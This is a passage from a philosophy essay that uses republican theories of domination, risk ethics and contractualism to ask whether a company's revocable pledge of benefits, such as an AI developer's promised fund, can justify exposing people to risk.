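Lovett's theory suits the couple better because it starts from dependence. He holds that people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. In *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, Blunt (2015) draws four conditions for domination from Pettit and Lovett. Each party's actions must depend partly on the other's. One party must have more power. The weaker party must be unable to leave the relationship without unreasonable hardship, and must also be unable to check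 the stronger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett has since dropped the requirement of unequal power.

Offers, like threats, can create this sort of power. *Civic Republican Medical Ethics* cites Lovett's example of an enormous retailer that need not threaten its suppliers, because they know what they would lose without its orders. Lovett denies that the power to worsen people's choices matters more than the power to improve them, so he need not decide whether a withheld bonus is a loss or a missing gain.

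His theory gives a sensible answer about the stranger, because the man has no relationship with the stranger to leave. Its answer about the bonus depends on the job market. The bonus gives the employer little hold over the woman if she could find an equally good job within a week, but a strong hold if she has a large mortgage and there is no similar work nearby.

The plant is a harder case. A resident who would have to spend $20,000 to move will put up with a lot before she leaves, so by Lovett's test she is clearly in the owner's power. But the promised payment has little to do with this. She stays for her work, her children's school and her friends, and would be just as stuck if the owner had never promised anything. The difficulty of leaving explains the owner's power over her, but not what discretion over the payment adds to it.

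The power to withhold a benefit mostly adds leverage over people's other choices. Jaarte gives the example of a landlord who can evict a tenant at will. If ballots are open and she has nowhere else to live, his power over her housing also lets him tell her how to vote. A promised payment can work the same way. The owner could hint that people who petition against a second chimney shouldn't expect their $2,000. According to figures Jaarte cites, most Americans could not meet an unexpected $1,000 expense without going into debt, so many residents would hesitate to petition. The leverage is weaker where people can do without the money, and it disappears if the owner has no way to pay some residents and not others.

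### The republican case against charity

Republicans' suspicion of charity is older than any of these theories. Mary Wollstonecraft wrote in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792) that "it is justice, not charity, that is wanting in the world". People can insist on justice, but they can only hope for charity and be grateful when it comes. This contrast does not settle which benefits are matters of justice, though, and a critic who sees the $2,000 as a gift will not agree that the residents should be able to insist on it.

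Modern republicans usually hold that the power to withhold a benefit is domination only when people need the benefit to meet their basic needs. Taylor (2018), in *Donation without Domination*, quotes Lovett and Pettit, who both take this view but for different reasons. Lovett thinks that people who cannot meet their basic needs without somebody's help are dominated if that person may arbitrarily withhold it. Pettit thinks that people who desperately need a rich benefactor will not dare to complain when he interferes in other parts of their lives, which puts them in "the classic position of the dominated supplicant". Pettit can therefore keep his definition of domination, because needing the benefactor's help exposes people to his interference even if a refusal to help would not itself be interference.

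Taylor's example is Pullman, Illinois, a company town that George Pullman built for his workers in the early 1880s. Residents had indoor plumbing, gas, vaccination against smallpox, free schools and a man-made lake, which was far more than most working families could expect. Pullman also banned alcohol, had the homes inspected for cleanliness and restricted speech and the press. He allowed only one church, which he owned, and charged so much rent for it that it usually stood empty. He kept rival charities out of the town. The workers' need for the benefits he provided allowed him to control other parts of their lives.

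Other critics of philanthropy are concerned with its effect on citizens in general. Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that we should judge giving by the relationships it creates as well as by the good it does. Even generous donors may set themselves above the people they help, or take decisions that the public should take. In their collection *Wealth and Power* (2023), which includes a chapter by Saunders-Hastings on corporate social responsibility, Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen count the unaccountable power of philanthropists among the ways private wealth becomes power over others. Blunt (2022), in *The Gates Foundation, global health and domination*, offers a republican critique of philanthropy across borders. This criticism would apply to a corporate fund large enough to set priorities for a whole society. But every citizen could make it, including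 those who bear no risk from the company, so it doesn't show that people who do bear that risk have a special complaint.

Taylor himself defends private charity by comparing it to a labour market. A worker with only one possible employer is at that employer's mercy, while a worker with many can leave a bad one. In the same way, he argues, poor people who can choose among many donors are not in the power of any of them. He thinks the state would have to make this possible by stopping charities from colluding, telling people where they could find help, and subsidising giving. Pettit has partly conceded the point, allowing that needy people might escape domination if there were enough benefactors for them to depend on none in particular.

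Competition would do less for the plant's neighbours. Other donors might give them $2,000, but the risk gives those donors no special reason to do so. The residents could also buy insurance. In a competitive market, cover for the average loss might cost each of them a little over $1,000. They would then be protected without the owner's help, but they would be paying for protection against a risk she created.

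### Power over both the risk and the remedy

The clearest difference between the plant owner and the stranger is that the owner has already exposed the residents to a risk. If she keeps her money, they are left with that risk, whereas a stranger who keeps hers leaves people as they were.

The difference bears on Pettit's definition. He describes a person in someone else's power as having lost each of her original options and gained a conditional one in its place. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, puts this in symbols. People who could once choose *x* can now choose only *x\**, which is *x* if the other party allows it. The residents could once live in the town without the risk. Now they can live there only with the risk, and they get $2,000 for bearing it only if the owner still feels like paying. On this view, the risk and the payment are parts of a single option, and the owner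 sets both. Cancelling the payment would make that option worse, so her discretion over the money is a power to interfere even in the years when she pays.

Suppose a retired banker with no connection to the plant had promised the $2,000 and then changed his mind. The residents would be just as poor as if the owner had cancelled, and just as unable to sue. But they would not have much of a complaint against the banker. They would still have one against the owner, because she had put them at risk.

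A critic may object that this argument assumes what it is meant to prove. If the owner has a duty to compensate the residents, she wrongs them by not paying, and there is no need to mention domination. Pettit in particular wants to identify domination without first settling who owes what to whom. But the argument needs only a comparison with the options people had before the owner acted, and what those options were is a question of fact that doesn't depend on any duty. Republicans still have to explain why that is the right comparison. Their best answer is probably that otherwise anyone could escape the charge of interference by first worsening people's options and then calling the repair a gift.

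But the argument covers only part of the payment. The promised $2,000 is twice the average loss, so half compensates for the risk and half is a gift like the stranger's. (For the one resident in a thousand who suffers the loss, $2,000 covers almost none of it.) A company's fund might divide the same way. Money for workers who had lost their jobs to the company's products would be a remedy, while money to relieve poverty the company did not help cause would be a gift. Republicans can call the company's discretion over the remedy a power to interfere, but they would need one of the other arguments to say the same about the gift.

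### Benefits that have to be robust

Pettit offers a different way to look at kept promises in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), a book about goods that nobody can provide just by behaving well on a particular day. Friendship is one example. An acquaintance in a good mood may be as helpful as a friend, but a friend would also help in a range of other circumstances, including some in which helping was inconvenient or she felt less like it. Pettit thinks honesty and respect have the same structure. Each consists in providing something simple, such as the truth or freedom from interference, and being disposed to keep providing it even if one's inclinations changed.

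This fits fairly well the case of a resident who receives the $2,000 on time but may lack the assurance that the owner would have paid after a bad year or a quarrel. But money is not itself a good of this kind, because a banknote found in the street buys as much as one paid under a contract. To criticise the owner on this basis, republicans would have to show that she owed the residents something more than money, such as respect. The most likely reason she would owe them this is that she exposed them to the risk, so the argument depends on her control of both the risk and the remedy.

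Friendship also shows that a benefit can be dependable without being enforceable. People can depend on a friend's help because of the friend's character, and a law that compelled friends to help one another would damage the friendships it was meant to protect. *Civic Republican Medical Ethics* similarly concedes that holding family and friends to account for how much they help would be neither practicable nor desirable, so it recommends making sure that sick people can get support elsewhere. Republicans cannot easily accept the plant owner's character as a substitute for enforcement, since most of them think that she would still dominate the residents even if her character guaranteed the payment. Character is also a less secure guarantee in a company, because the honest director who made the promise may retire or lose her seat.

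### Comparing the three cases

| Reply | Stranger's possible gift | Discretionary bonus | Plant owner's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have relied on the money | No loss, unless she encouraged him to count on it | A loss, so far as the couple acted on it | A loss only for residents who acted on the promise |
| Leaving is costly | Nothing to leave | Depends on the job market and the mortgage | Leaving is costly, mostly for reasons other than the payment |
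| The provider also controls the risk | No | Usually not | Yes, for the part of the payment that makes up for the risk |
| The good has to be robust | Not between strangers | Perhaps, if the employer owes her staff honest dealing | Yes, if the owner owes the residents respect |

Reliance and the losses from leaving explain most of what is troubling about the bonus, but not enough of what is troubling about the plant. A resident who never counted on the payment, and who could move tomorrow without losing anything, would still have a complaint that the man in the stranger's will does not have. Only the owner's control of the risk explains that complaint.

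An employer can have this double power too. If she had cut the woman's salary by $10,000 and then introduced the bonus to partly make up for the cut, the bonus would be a remedy for something she had done, and her discretion over it would be much more like the plant owner's.

### Opportunity and structure

Gädeke would add a condition missing from all four replies. Her example is a mugger who points a gun at somebody in a park. Pettit thinks the mugger dominates his victim, but Gädeke sees a dilemma. If being able to shoot someone is enough for domination, the mugger dominates everyone within range, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person he threatens, domination is no longer distinct from interference.

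Gädeke's solution is to separate two kinds of power. A mugger in an otherwise equal society has only an opportunistic capacity to interfere, which he loses when a police officer arrives, so he is dangerous but does not dominate anyone. In a society that tolerates the mugging of women, his capacity to interfere with women is robust. It does not depend on luck, because witnesses, police and courts will let him get away with it. Gädeke calls these people peripheral agents. They sustain the norms and practices that give the mugger his power, but they do not dominate the victim themselves.

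By this standard, a plant owner who broke the emissions rules and had so far avoided the inspectors would not dominate her neighbours. But the law lets the owner in the example expose people without asking them, no court would order her to pay, and her bank and customers still deal with her. The power would remain even if the inspector or the owner changed, so it has the lasting basis that Gädeke requires.

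The stranger's power to refuse also rests on a lasting structure, since property law allows her to keep her money and the courts would back her against anyone who tried to take it. A lasting structure is therefore not enough to turn a refusal to give into domination. Gädeke also requires that the structure systematically empower some people and disempower others. Property law may do that to the destitute, who need what the rich can refuse them, but it hardly does so to a comfortable man who might have inherited $2,000.

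MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, reaches a related conclusion from a case invented by Andreas Schmidt. In a lawless town in the Wild West, everyone is such a good shot that whoever draws first will kill the other. The inhabitants all have equal arbitrary power over one another, which Schmidt counts as mutual domination. MacRae replies that nobody in the town is subordinate, and that inferior status is a central part of what people object to in masters and despots. If he is right, it matters what the residents can do to the plant owner. If they could vote to close the plant as easily as she could cancel the payment, their arrangement with her might still be bad, but they would not be in an inferior position.

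### When several companies share the power

The plant has one owner, but the risks of AI come from several competing companies. Pettit has written that only an agent can dominate, and that a group counts as an agent only if its members are organised to act together. He and Lovett have a good reason to be strict, because some combination of other people could nearly always stop a person from doing what she wants. If that were enough for domination, everyone would be dominated all the time.

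Lovett allows for groups that are not quite organised, which he calls latent teams. Their members have already solved the problem of how to act together, or are about to. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a smart restaurant where a homeless man comes in to use the restroom. Any customer who wants him out can expect the other customers and the staff to help. A roomful of students who dislike their professor is not usually a latent team, because no student can count on the rest to join in. AI companies that had settled on common terms for compensating displaced workers would resemble the customers, while rivals that merely watched one another would be more like the students.

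Jaarte thinks that people can be dominated by others who are not acting as a team. In his main example, a government wins an election on a promise to raise corporate taxes, and hundreds of investors, acting separately, signal that they will move their money abroad. The government gives in. In a simpler example, two chemical plants sit on opposite banks of a river. Neither plant's waste would harm the fish on its own, but together they would form a poison. Without consulting each other, the two owners each tell a fisherman that they will keep their waste out of the river only if he pays the $1,000 a month that disposal costs. He needs to pay only one of them, so neither owner has the power to make him pay, but he still has to pay one or the other. Jaarte concludes that the owners dominate him as a "diffuse collective", a set of people who behave alike without acting together.

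The example is also a problem for Taylor, because the fisherman has the choice that Taylor recommends. He can turn either owner down and go to the other, but both make the same demand, so the choice does him very little good. The authorities would also find no collusion to break up.

Because Jaarte does not require a dominator to be an agent, he accepts that a diffuse collective dominates only when its members' shared behaviour actually interferes with people. Without that behaviour, nothing would unite them as a collective. His theory is therefore useful against a group of companies that are all imposing a risk, but much less useful against their discretion over benefits. If every company kept its pledge, there would be no shared practice of withholding, and Jaarte would have nothing to object to in the pledges, because an objection to promises that are kept needs a particular agent who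 could break them.

Companies might also say that competition leaves them no choice about the risk. Jaarte considers a similar defence of investors, who may have to move their money or go out of business. He replies that most markets are less competitive than that, and that it is hard in practice to tell a necessary move from a merely profitable one. He adds that a murderer is still a murderer even if somebody else would have killed the victim a second later. This last reply shows that a company takes part in the interference, but not that it could have spared people the risk by stopping. Similarly, the fisherman's fish will still die if only one owner changes her mind after both have dumped their waste.

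Pledges are simpler in one respect, because whoever makes one can cancel it. But sharing the risk changes how much of a pledge counts as a remedy. Suppose five owners each add an equal share of the 1 in 1,000 risk, and one of them promises every resident $2,000. Her share of the average loss is $200, so the other $1,800 is closer to a gift, or to a payment on behalf of the owners who promised nothing. If the plants are like the two on the river, which cause harm only in combination, there is no obvious way to divide the harm into shares.

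## Why might an unsecured benefit fail to justify a risk?

Even if the plant owner dominates the residents by keeping control of their payment, republicans still need a principle that explains why this objectionable dependence prevents the payment from justifying the risk. The closest work is about power over risks rather than benefits, and it begins with people who objected to risks that never harmed them.

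### The cars in Chandler and the cleaners in San Francisco

Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, take two cases from *New York Times* reports. In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets, threw rocks at them and waved guns. One car had nearly hit the O'Polkas' ten-year-old son, and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to be part of a "beta test". In March 2020 janitors at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that their contractors had sent them, without warning, to clean rooms where people infected with the coronavirus had worked. Amazon had taken great care to inform and protect its technology and finance staff. Ms Carrion, who had a similar experience cleaning for Citigroup, asked, "So who guarantees my safety?"

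Neither Carrion nor the O'Polkas were physically harmed. The philosopher Judith Thomson calls a risk that never turns into harm a pure risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the people who bore these risks were still wronged, and try to explain why. Most of the plant's neighbours are in the same position, since about 999 in 1,000 will never suffer the loss.

Existing explanations usually start from simpler cases, such as a drunk driver who speeds past someone, or a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend and never tells him. Aaron James holds that people have an interest in avoiding risks they do not control. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that this identifies what the sleeping friend lacks, but does not explain what is wrong with someone else having that control. Rahul Kumar argues that the drunk driver violates a legitimate expectation that drivers will keep the danger within limits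 others could reasonably accept. Kumar also remarks that the driver takes another person's life in his hands, but Maheshwari and Nyholm object that this remark plays no part in his explanation.

John Oberdiek makes more use of the idea. He argues that people who impose risks claim an authority over others' lives that they do not have, and that they narrow others' safe options much as laying traps in their path would. But Carrion's employers really could decide which rooms she cleaned and what she knew about them, and she objected to that power. Maria Paola Ferretti treats a risk as an actual interference that shrinks a person's options. Maheshwari and Nyholm agree that it often is one, but think that by counting options she overlooks who has power over whom.

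Their own proposal, the Domination Account, holds that imposing a risk dominates people when it makes their safety depend on the will of whoever imposes it, or when it is an exercise of uncontrolled power over their safe options. In Chandler, the companies could run the trials at will and with impunity. They had moved testing from states such as California to Arizona, where regulation was lighter, and no law required anybody to consult the residents. Dependence matters too. A swimmer who can easily change coaches is not dominated by a coach who pushes her a little too hard. Carrion, however, might have lost her job by refusing a shift, and the employers who endangered her were also responsible for protecting her.

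Domination usually involves unequal power, but Maheshwari and Nyholm do not require this. Two drunk drivers heading towards each other are equals, yet each has power over the other's life. MacRae, who thinks domination requires an inferior, would presumably call this dangerous but not domination.

The account explains why people who escaped harm might still complain. Carrion was asking about her next shift as much as her last one, and counting past injuries would not have answered her question. The account also explains some of the burdens of living with such risks, because people who could be exposed again have to keep watch and take expensive precautions.

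### Three objections, and a difficulty about benefits

Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that imposing a risk can deepen existing domination or extend it to a new part of someone's life. For example, an employer who controlled only a cleaner's hours now controls her health as well. This is their answer to a critic who may suspect that the risk to Carrion was only a symptom of the considerable power employers already had over cleaners.

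Another critic may find the account too narrow. In 2018 the researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of two baby girls, which exposed them to a risk of cancer and other disease. That seems wrong, but hardly because it reduced the babies' republican freedom, and the same goes for playing Russian roulette on a sleeping dog. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that some risks are wrong for other reasons, such as a failure of care, and claim only to explain a large class of wrongful risks.

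The most important objection for pledges is that the account covers too much. Drivers and people who throw frisbees in parks expose passers-by to a slight risk at their own discretion. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination may give us only a *pro tanto* reason against these activities, a reason that can be outweighed, and that their benefits often do outweigh it. Yet earlier in the paper they write that a risk that sets up a dominating relationship is likely to be impermissible regardless of its benefits. The two statements are compatible if the earlier one is only about serious domination. But if benefits can outweigh domination in the park, they must also have some weight in other cases, and the remaining disagreement is about how much weight they have.

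Maheshwari and Nyholm do not distinguish between secured and unsecured benefits either. They mention that Carrion would still receive her wages and that Mr O'Polka might one day gain from self-driving cars, but hold that neither benefit outweighs the complaint. Carrion could presumably have gone to court for unpaid wages, while nobody owed Mr O'Polka a better taxi service. If both benefits fail, it is because of the power over the risk, regardless of whether the benefit is secured. The republican objection to pledges therefore needs further support from elsewhere.

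### A justification for each person

An unsecured benefit might fail to justify a risk if whoever imposes the risk owes a justification to each person who bears it. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, assumes that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be put at risk by others, and asks when other considerations override that right. He calls this the exemption problem. Professional risk analysts answer that a risk is acceptable if the total benefits exceed the total risks, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

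Hansson thinks this answer ignores the people involved. In his example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each. Sending him in leads to 0.9 expected deaths, compared with 10 from releasing the gas, so under the analysts' rule the manager should send him in. Hansson believes that a rational manager could refuse to do so, because it would be unfair to the repairman. The same rule lets a whole country's profits from a polluting industry outweigh the illnesses of the people who live next to it.

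Hansson argues that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". A stricter rule, which allowed a risk only if the person who bears it gets a greater benefit from it, would rule out most of modern life. A stranger's drive through Stockholm does nothing for the pedestrians he endangers, but they may drive too, and everyone may be better off if everyone has permission. People can also exchange different risks. Those who live near a factory may never use its product, but they may use something made in another town, whose residents buy the first factory's goods. Hansson also requires the system to be fair, because otherwise a society could give its lower class nearly all the dangerous work and leave them only slightly better off than they would be outside society. To meet his condition, we must give sufficient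 reasons for exposing each person to the risk, not just for accepting the risk in general.

Suppose the plant owner has to justify the risk to one resident and points to the $2,000. The resident can answer that she already bears the risk, while the owner still has the money and may not hand it over. If the owner changes her mind, the resident will have been exposed to the risk for nothing. In effect, the owner would decide after the event whether the exposure had been justified. A man who takes his neighbour's car without asking, planning to leave $50 on the seat unless he thinks better of it, is in a similar position. He may well leave the money, but it would be strange for him to cite it as his justification while he is still deciding whether to leave it.

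Hansson's wording gives this argument some support. He writes that a person exposed to risks has "a right to require" a fair share of the advantages, and the resident cannot require what the owner may withhold. His example of driving also fits, because people who put up with traffic get permission to drive, which no other driver can take away.

The example of the two factories fits less well. Hansson counts the distant factory's product among the advantages that may justify a risk, even though no customer has a right to its continued production and the owners could close the factory next week. Similarly, a reservoir that endangers a village may water its fields only if it rains, but the villagers would be foolish to ignore the water until it arrived. People reasonably take uncertain benefits into account, so it is too simple to object that the benefit is "not yet hers". The objection has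 to be that the owner controls whether the benefit arrives, and therefore whether exposing people to the risk was justified, whereas nobody controls the rain.

### What contractualists would ask

Contractualists have the most developed theory of justifying actions to each person. According to T. M. Scanlon, who founded the modern version, an action is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and may not add their complaints together. If we could spare ten million people a slight discomfort by killing Bob, Bob's objection would prevail, because none of the ten million has a complaint as strong as his.

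When nobody knows who will suffer, contractualists disagree about whether to consider people's objections before or after the harm occurs. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, and Kumar both defend the *ex ante* view, on which objections depend on each person's prospects beforehand. *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, a critical article, defines this as the view that the strength of a person's claim depends on the expected value a policy gives her in advance. On the *ex post* view, if we can foresee that somebody will be badly hurt, we should give that person's objection its full weight, even though we don't yet know who it will be.

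Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, compares the two using an example of Kumar's. Jeb is an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. He and ten million others each have a one in a million chance of being hit by debris, and Jeb loses an arm when a piece falls on him. Kumar thinks a principle permitting air travel can be justified even to Jeb if it requires airlines to take due care and gives anyone injured "a claim to compensation". Cai (2022), in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, likewise asks for a "guarantee" that victims will be compensated, so an airline's good intentions would not be enough for either Kumar or Cai.

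Kumar's reason for demanding a claim is less obvious, because Jeb's one in a million chance of injury looks small enough to justify air travel without compensation. Endörfer, drawing on Cai, explains it by arguing that people can reasonably reject a principle if another would give them better prospects while burdening everyone else about equally. Compensation improves Jeb's prospects, so he can reject a principle that permits flying without it.

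The same argument applies to the plant. Residents might live under a principle that lets the owner expose them to the risk in return for a promise of payment, or under one that requires an enforceable payment. If there is any doubt about whether she will pay, the second principle gives each resident a better prospect. An owner who means to pay loses little under it besides a lawyer's fee and the freedom to change her mind, and she can't reasonably offer the residents that freedom as a reason to accept less. She might have better reasons, such as not yet knowing who ought to receive the money or how much she will have, but a contract could allow for these by committing a share of profits instead of a fixed sum, or by letting somebody independent choose the recipients.

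This is a good argument for securing the payment, but it supports a weaker claim than the republican premise. It compares two principles, and the residents object to the promise because something better was available. If no court could enforce the payment, or if enforcing it cost more than the payment was worth, the promise might be the best anyone could offer, and the residents might have to give it some weight.

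The argument also fails where republicans most need it, when the owner is certain to pay. A contract then improves nobody's prospects, so an *ex ante* contractualist has no reason of this kind to ask for one. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a variant of the view in which people's complaints depend on the objective risk rather than on what anyone knows. This makes no difference here, since an owner who is certain to pay poses no risk on either version.

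However, Kumar also distinguishes instrumental reasons for rejecting a principle, which concern what a person stands to gain or lose from it, from intrinsic reasons, which concern what it means to permit a certain kind of conduct, whatever the consequences. Endörfer mentions stigmatising, unfair and autonomy-threatening conduct as examples. A republican could say that residents have an intrinsic reason to reject any principle that lets people endanger others and then decide for themselves whether to make up for it. Residents would have this reason even if the owner always paid. This is probably the best available version of the principle about justification that the republican argument has been missing. It also answers the complaint that Kumar leaves out the drunk driver's power over other people's lives.

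The objection still has to be defended against someone who does not share it when the payment is certain to come. The residents could also express it in more than one way. They might reject any exposure that relies on an unsecured benefit, or they might accept the exposure and separately insist that anyone who promises to make up for a risk make that promise binding.

### Two wrongs or one?

Critics of the republican objection should insist on this second possibility, that the expected benefits may justify the risk while the dependence is a separate wrong with a separate remedy. In one example that supports this reply, a company stores fuel beside a village, which adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that any given house will burn down. The company also keeps a fire crew, which it sends to every fire in the village although no contract obliges it to. The crew has reduced the risk from ordinary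 fires by 2 in 1,000. The villagers are therefore safer than they were before the depot opened, but their extra safety depends on the company's goodwill. They have good reason to ask for a written agreement about the crew. Yet few of them would say that the crew's work counts for nothing in the depot's favour until they have one.

Philosophers who write about compensation separate harms from wrongs in this way. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, imagines that Olsson steals Anderson's bicycle. A new bicycle would make up for the loss, but Olsson would still have violated Anderson's right to the old one. A critic may say that if a wrong can remain after the loss is repaired, then the repair can keep its value despite the wrong. The plant owner's payment could likewise make up for the risk, even if there is something wrong with how she pays it.

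The reply is weaker when the benefit comes after the risk. The fire crew protects the village during the same years that the depot endangers it. If the company withdraws the crew, the villagers can object to the depot from then on, but they have already had the benefit that made up for the earlier years. The plant's neighbours bear their risk first, so if the owner cancels the benefit, nothing will have made up for the risk they have already borne. AI companies' pledges are mostly like the plant case, because the companies are developing the technology now and have set few dates for paying anyone.

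Endörfer's discussion of Jeb suggests a further problem. Some *ex ante* contractualists say that the airline did not wrong Jeb by flying over him, but that other people have a separate duty to help him once he is hurt. Endörfer asks how much help. If the duty provides as much as the $500,000 that would fully make up for Jeb's injury, it amounts to compensation, and *ex post* contractualists could permit air travel on the same terms. If it provides only a lift to hospital, it is callous. Anyone who treats the owner's discretion as a separate wrong faces a similar question. If her duty to give it up is so strict that she must either sign a contract or close the plant, republicans get nearly everything they wanted. If the duty is weak, she may go on exposing people to the risk for years without ever having to keep her promise.

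### What would decide between them

The two views differ in practice only if the owner refuses to sign a contract. On the view that an unsecured benefit cannot justify the risk, she must then stop exposing the residents unless she has some other justification. On the view that her discretion is a separate wrong, she may keep the plant running, and the residents have a grievance only about the terms of the payment.

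The two views also disagree about what an owner did wrong if she paid her neighbours in full for ten years without a contract and then signed one. On the republican view, she exposed them to a risk without justification for all that time, while on the other view the risk was acceptable but she kept a power she should have given up. Many people would find the republican verdict too harsh if her neighbours had received every payment on time, though less harsh if she had refused several requests for a contract.

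So the answer may vary by case, and it depends first on how much of the justification rests on the payment. If the plant also supplied the town with cheap electricity under a regulated tariff, and that alone outweighed the risk, the risk would still be justified even if an additional payment were insecure. If the payment is all the owner has to offer, the residents can fairly ask her to secure it before she exposes them to the risk. The case for treating the wrongs as one is also stronger if the benefit comes later than the risk, and if the owner could easily bind herself to pay but chooses not to.

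If an owner could easily secure a payment but doesn't, the payment therefore seems insufficient to justify a risk that nothing else justifies. This conclusion is weaker than the original premise, which held that such a payment could not even help justify the risk. It also leaves open whether a pledge could be enough when the people making it act in good faith but have no practical way to bind themselves. A large company with good lawyers would find it harder to claim that it has no way to do so.

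### Why a secured payment may not be enough

Suppose the owner does sign, and every resident now has an enforceable claim to $2,000. The following spring she decides to double production, which doubles the risk, and nobody in town can stop her. The residents' average loss is now $2,000, the same amount she pays them. Even if the payment rose with the risk, she would still choose how much danger they live with. Maheshwari and Nyholm likewise warn that people may remain dominated after being compensated. They would add to Hansson's condition a requirement that the system of risk-taking not involve domination.

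*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) first sorts the people concerned into those who are exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. One person can have several of these roles, and Hansson looks for combinations that are ethically troubling. A contract makes the plant's neighbours reliable beneficiaries as well as risk-bearers, but it doesn't make them decision-makers.

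If compensation were enough to justify a risk, people could buy the right to endanger others. Endörfer imagines someone who loads five of a revolver's six chambers, aims at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger once and fully compensates the stranger for any wound. Nobody thinks this is acceptable. Peter Railton similarly objected that, under Robert Nozick's theory of rights, compensation would become "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". Hayenhjelm adds that the price may be lowest for people who are already badly off, because a little food or shelter can leave them better off overall even after somebody has exploited them. She also argues that we can't infer that people consent just because compensation would leave them indifferent. They may be undecided or want to learn more first, and deciding for them takes that choice away.

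The plant owner's $2,000 is also badly designed as compensation. If 5,000 people live near the plant, paying everyone costs $10 million, while fully compensating the five or so who are harmed would cost about $5 million. *Ex post* contractualists would ask her to compensate those five instead, or at least as well. *Ex ante* contractualists find it harder to say why she should, which is Endörfer's main complaint against them. In Jeb's case, they have to treat paying 50 cents to everyone under the flight path as no worse than paying $500,000 to anyone who is hit, because the two have the same expected value.

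Residents who want some control over the risk cannot all have a veto. Hansson points out that if everyone could block every risk that others impose, people would stop one another from driving or heating their homes, resulting in "a society of stalemates". Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest giving people who bear risks a role in deciding about them, with a chance to contest decisions and hold the decision-makers to account, though they leave the details open. For the plant, this might mean a permit that limits emissions and that residents can challenge at renewal.

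Control matters even more when the possible harm is death, which Endörfer treats as a harm that money cannot compensate. Shares in a fund would be little use to people killed in the kind of catastrophe Anthropic has warned about, and an enforceable claim has value only if the courts and companies needed to honour it survive. Even if Anthropic secured every dollar of its Public Benefit Fund for displaced workers, that would do nothing to justify exposing them to a risk of death.

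Control over the risk can sometimes replace a contract. If the town could vote to close the plant, the owner would have a strong reason to pay, and the residents might not need a separate right to the money. The reverse is not true, because even a perfectly drafted contract for $2,000 gives a resident no say in whether the owner builds a second chimney.

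## Is it enough to discount a pledge by the chance that it will be kept?

A resident who cannot get a contract from the plant's owner still has to decide what the owner's promise is worth. On the discounting view, if *B* is the value of the promised benefit and *p* is the probability that the owner will keep her word, the pledge is worth *pB*. People who hold this view compare *pB* with the expected loss. If *pB* is at least as large, they think the pledge contributes enough to the justification for the risk.

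The expected loss near the plant is $1,000 per resident. If the owner promises each resident $2,000 and has a 90 per cent chance of paying, her promise is worth $1,800, and each resident gains $800 on average. Residents break even if the chance is 50 per cent. If it is only 40 per cent, the promise is worth $800, which is less than the expected loss, so someone who discounts pledges by the chance that they will be kept will object to the plant as firmly as a republican would.

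The same method covers an owner who might pay late or in part. If she has a 60 per cent chance of paying in full and a 30 per cent chance of paying half, her promise is worth $1,500. Delay can matter even more. A resident who could earn 5 per cent a year on her money should value a 90 per cent chance of $2,000 in ten years at about $1,105, which barely covers the risk. With a fifteen-year delay, the promise would be worth less than $1,000 even if the owner were certain to pay. A discounter therefore has good reason to complain about a pledge without a date, such as Anthropic's.

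Someone who discounts a pledge by the chance that it will be kept also doesn't have to value every dollar equally. Most people would pay more than $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1,000,000, which is partly why insurers can make a profit. If a resident would pay $1,500 to avoid that risk, the owner's promise breaks even for her at *p* = 0.75.

The view is most attractive when we compare two owners who impose the same risk, one who promises nothing and one who promises $2,000 and nearly always keeps her word. It is hard to believe that their justifications are equally poor, as they would be if unsecured benefits could not even help to justify a risk. A family deciding which of the two towns to live in would take the promise into account.

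### A promise and a claim with the same chance of payment

Imagine two towns that differ only in why the residents might not be paid. In one, the owner has promised the $2,000 and has the money, but there is a 10 per cent chance that she will decide to keep the money. In the other, the residents hold an enforceable claim, so the owner must pay whether she wants to or not, but there is a 10 per cent chance that her firm will be insolvent when the money is due and pay them nothing. A discounter would value the promise and the claim at $1,800 each and be indifferent between them.

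A republican would prefer the claim to the pledge. A resident with a claim still depends on the market for whatever the plant makes, but she does not depend on the owner's will. A firm that runs out of money fails to pay regardless of what its owner wants, whereas an owner who has only promised can keep the money simply because she wants to. In the 2026 paper, Pettit uses the old word "independency" for what free people have, because "independence" suggests that they depend on nothing at all, and nobody is free of every contingency.

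Republicans can still care about insolvency. Pettit distinguishes between obstacles that leave a person unable to take an option and power that puts her choice under somebody else's control. Strictly speaking, only control makes the choice unfree. But he adds that a person who lacks the ability is not even a candidate for freedom in that choice, and that lacking it can make her easier to dominate. He can therefore agree that an unpaid resident is badly off whatever the reason. Thomas Hobbes went further and held that any external obstacle, even a natural one, takes away people's freedom if it stops them from doing what they want. A discounter's view of the missing $2,000 is closer to Hobbes's, since she counts the loss the same way whether a person or a market caused it.

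She can still agree that breaking a promise is worse behaviour than going bankrupt, but she denies that this makes the promise worth less to the residents beforehand.

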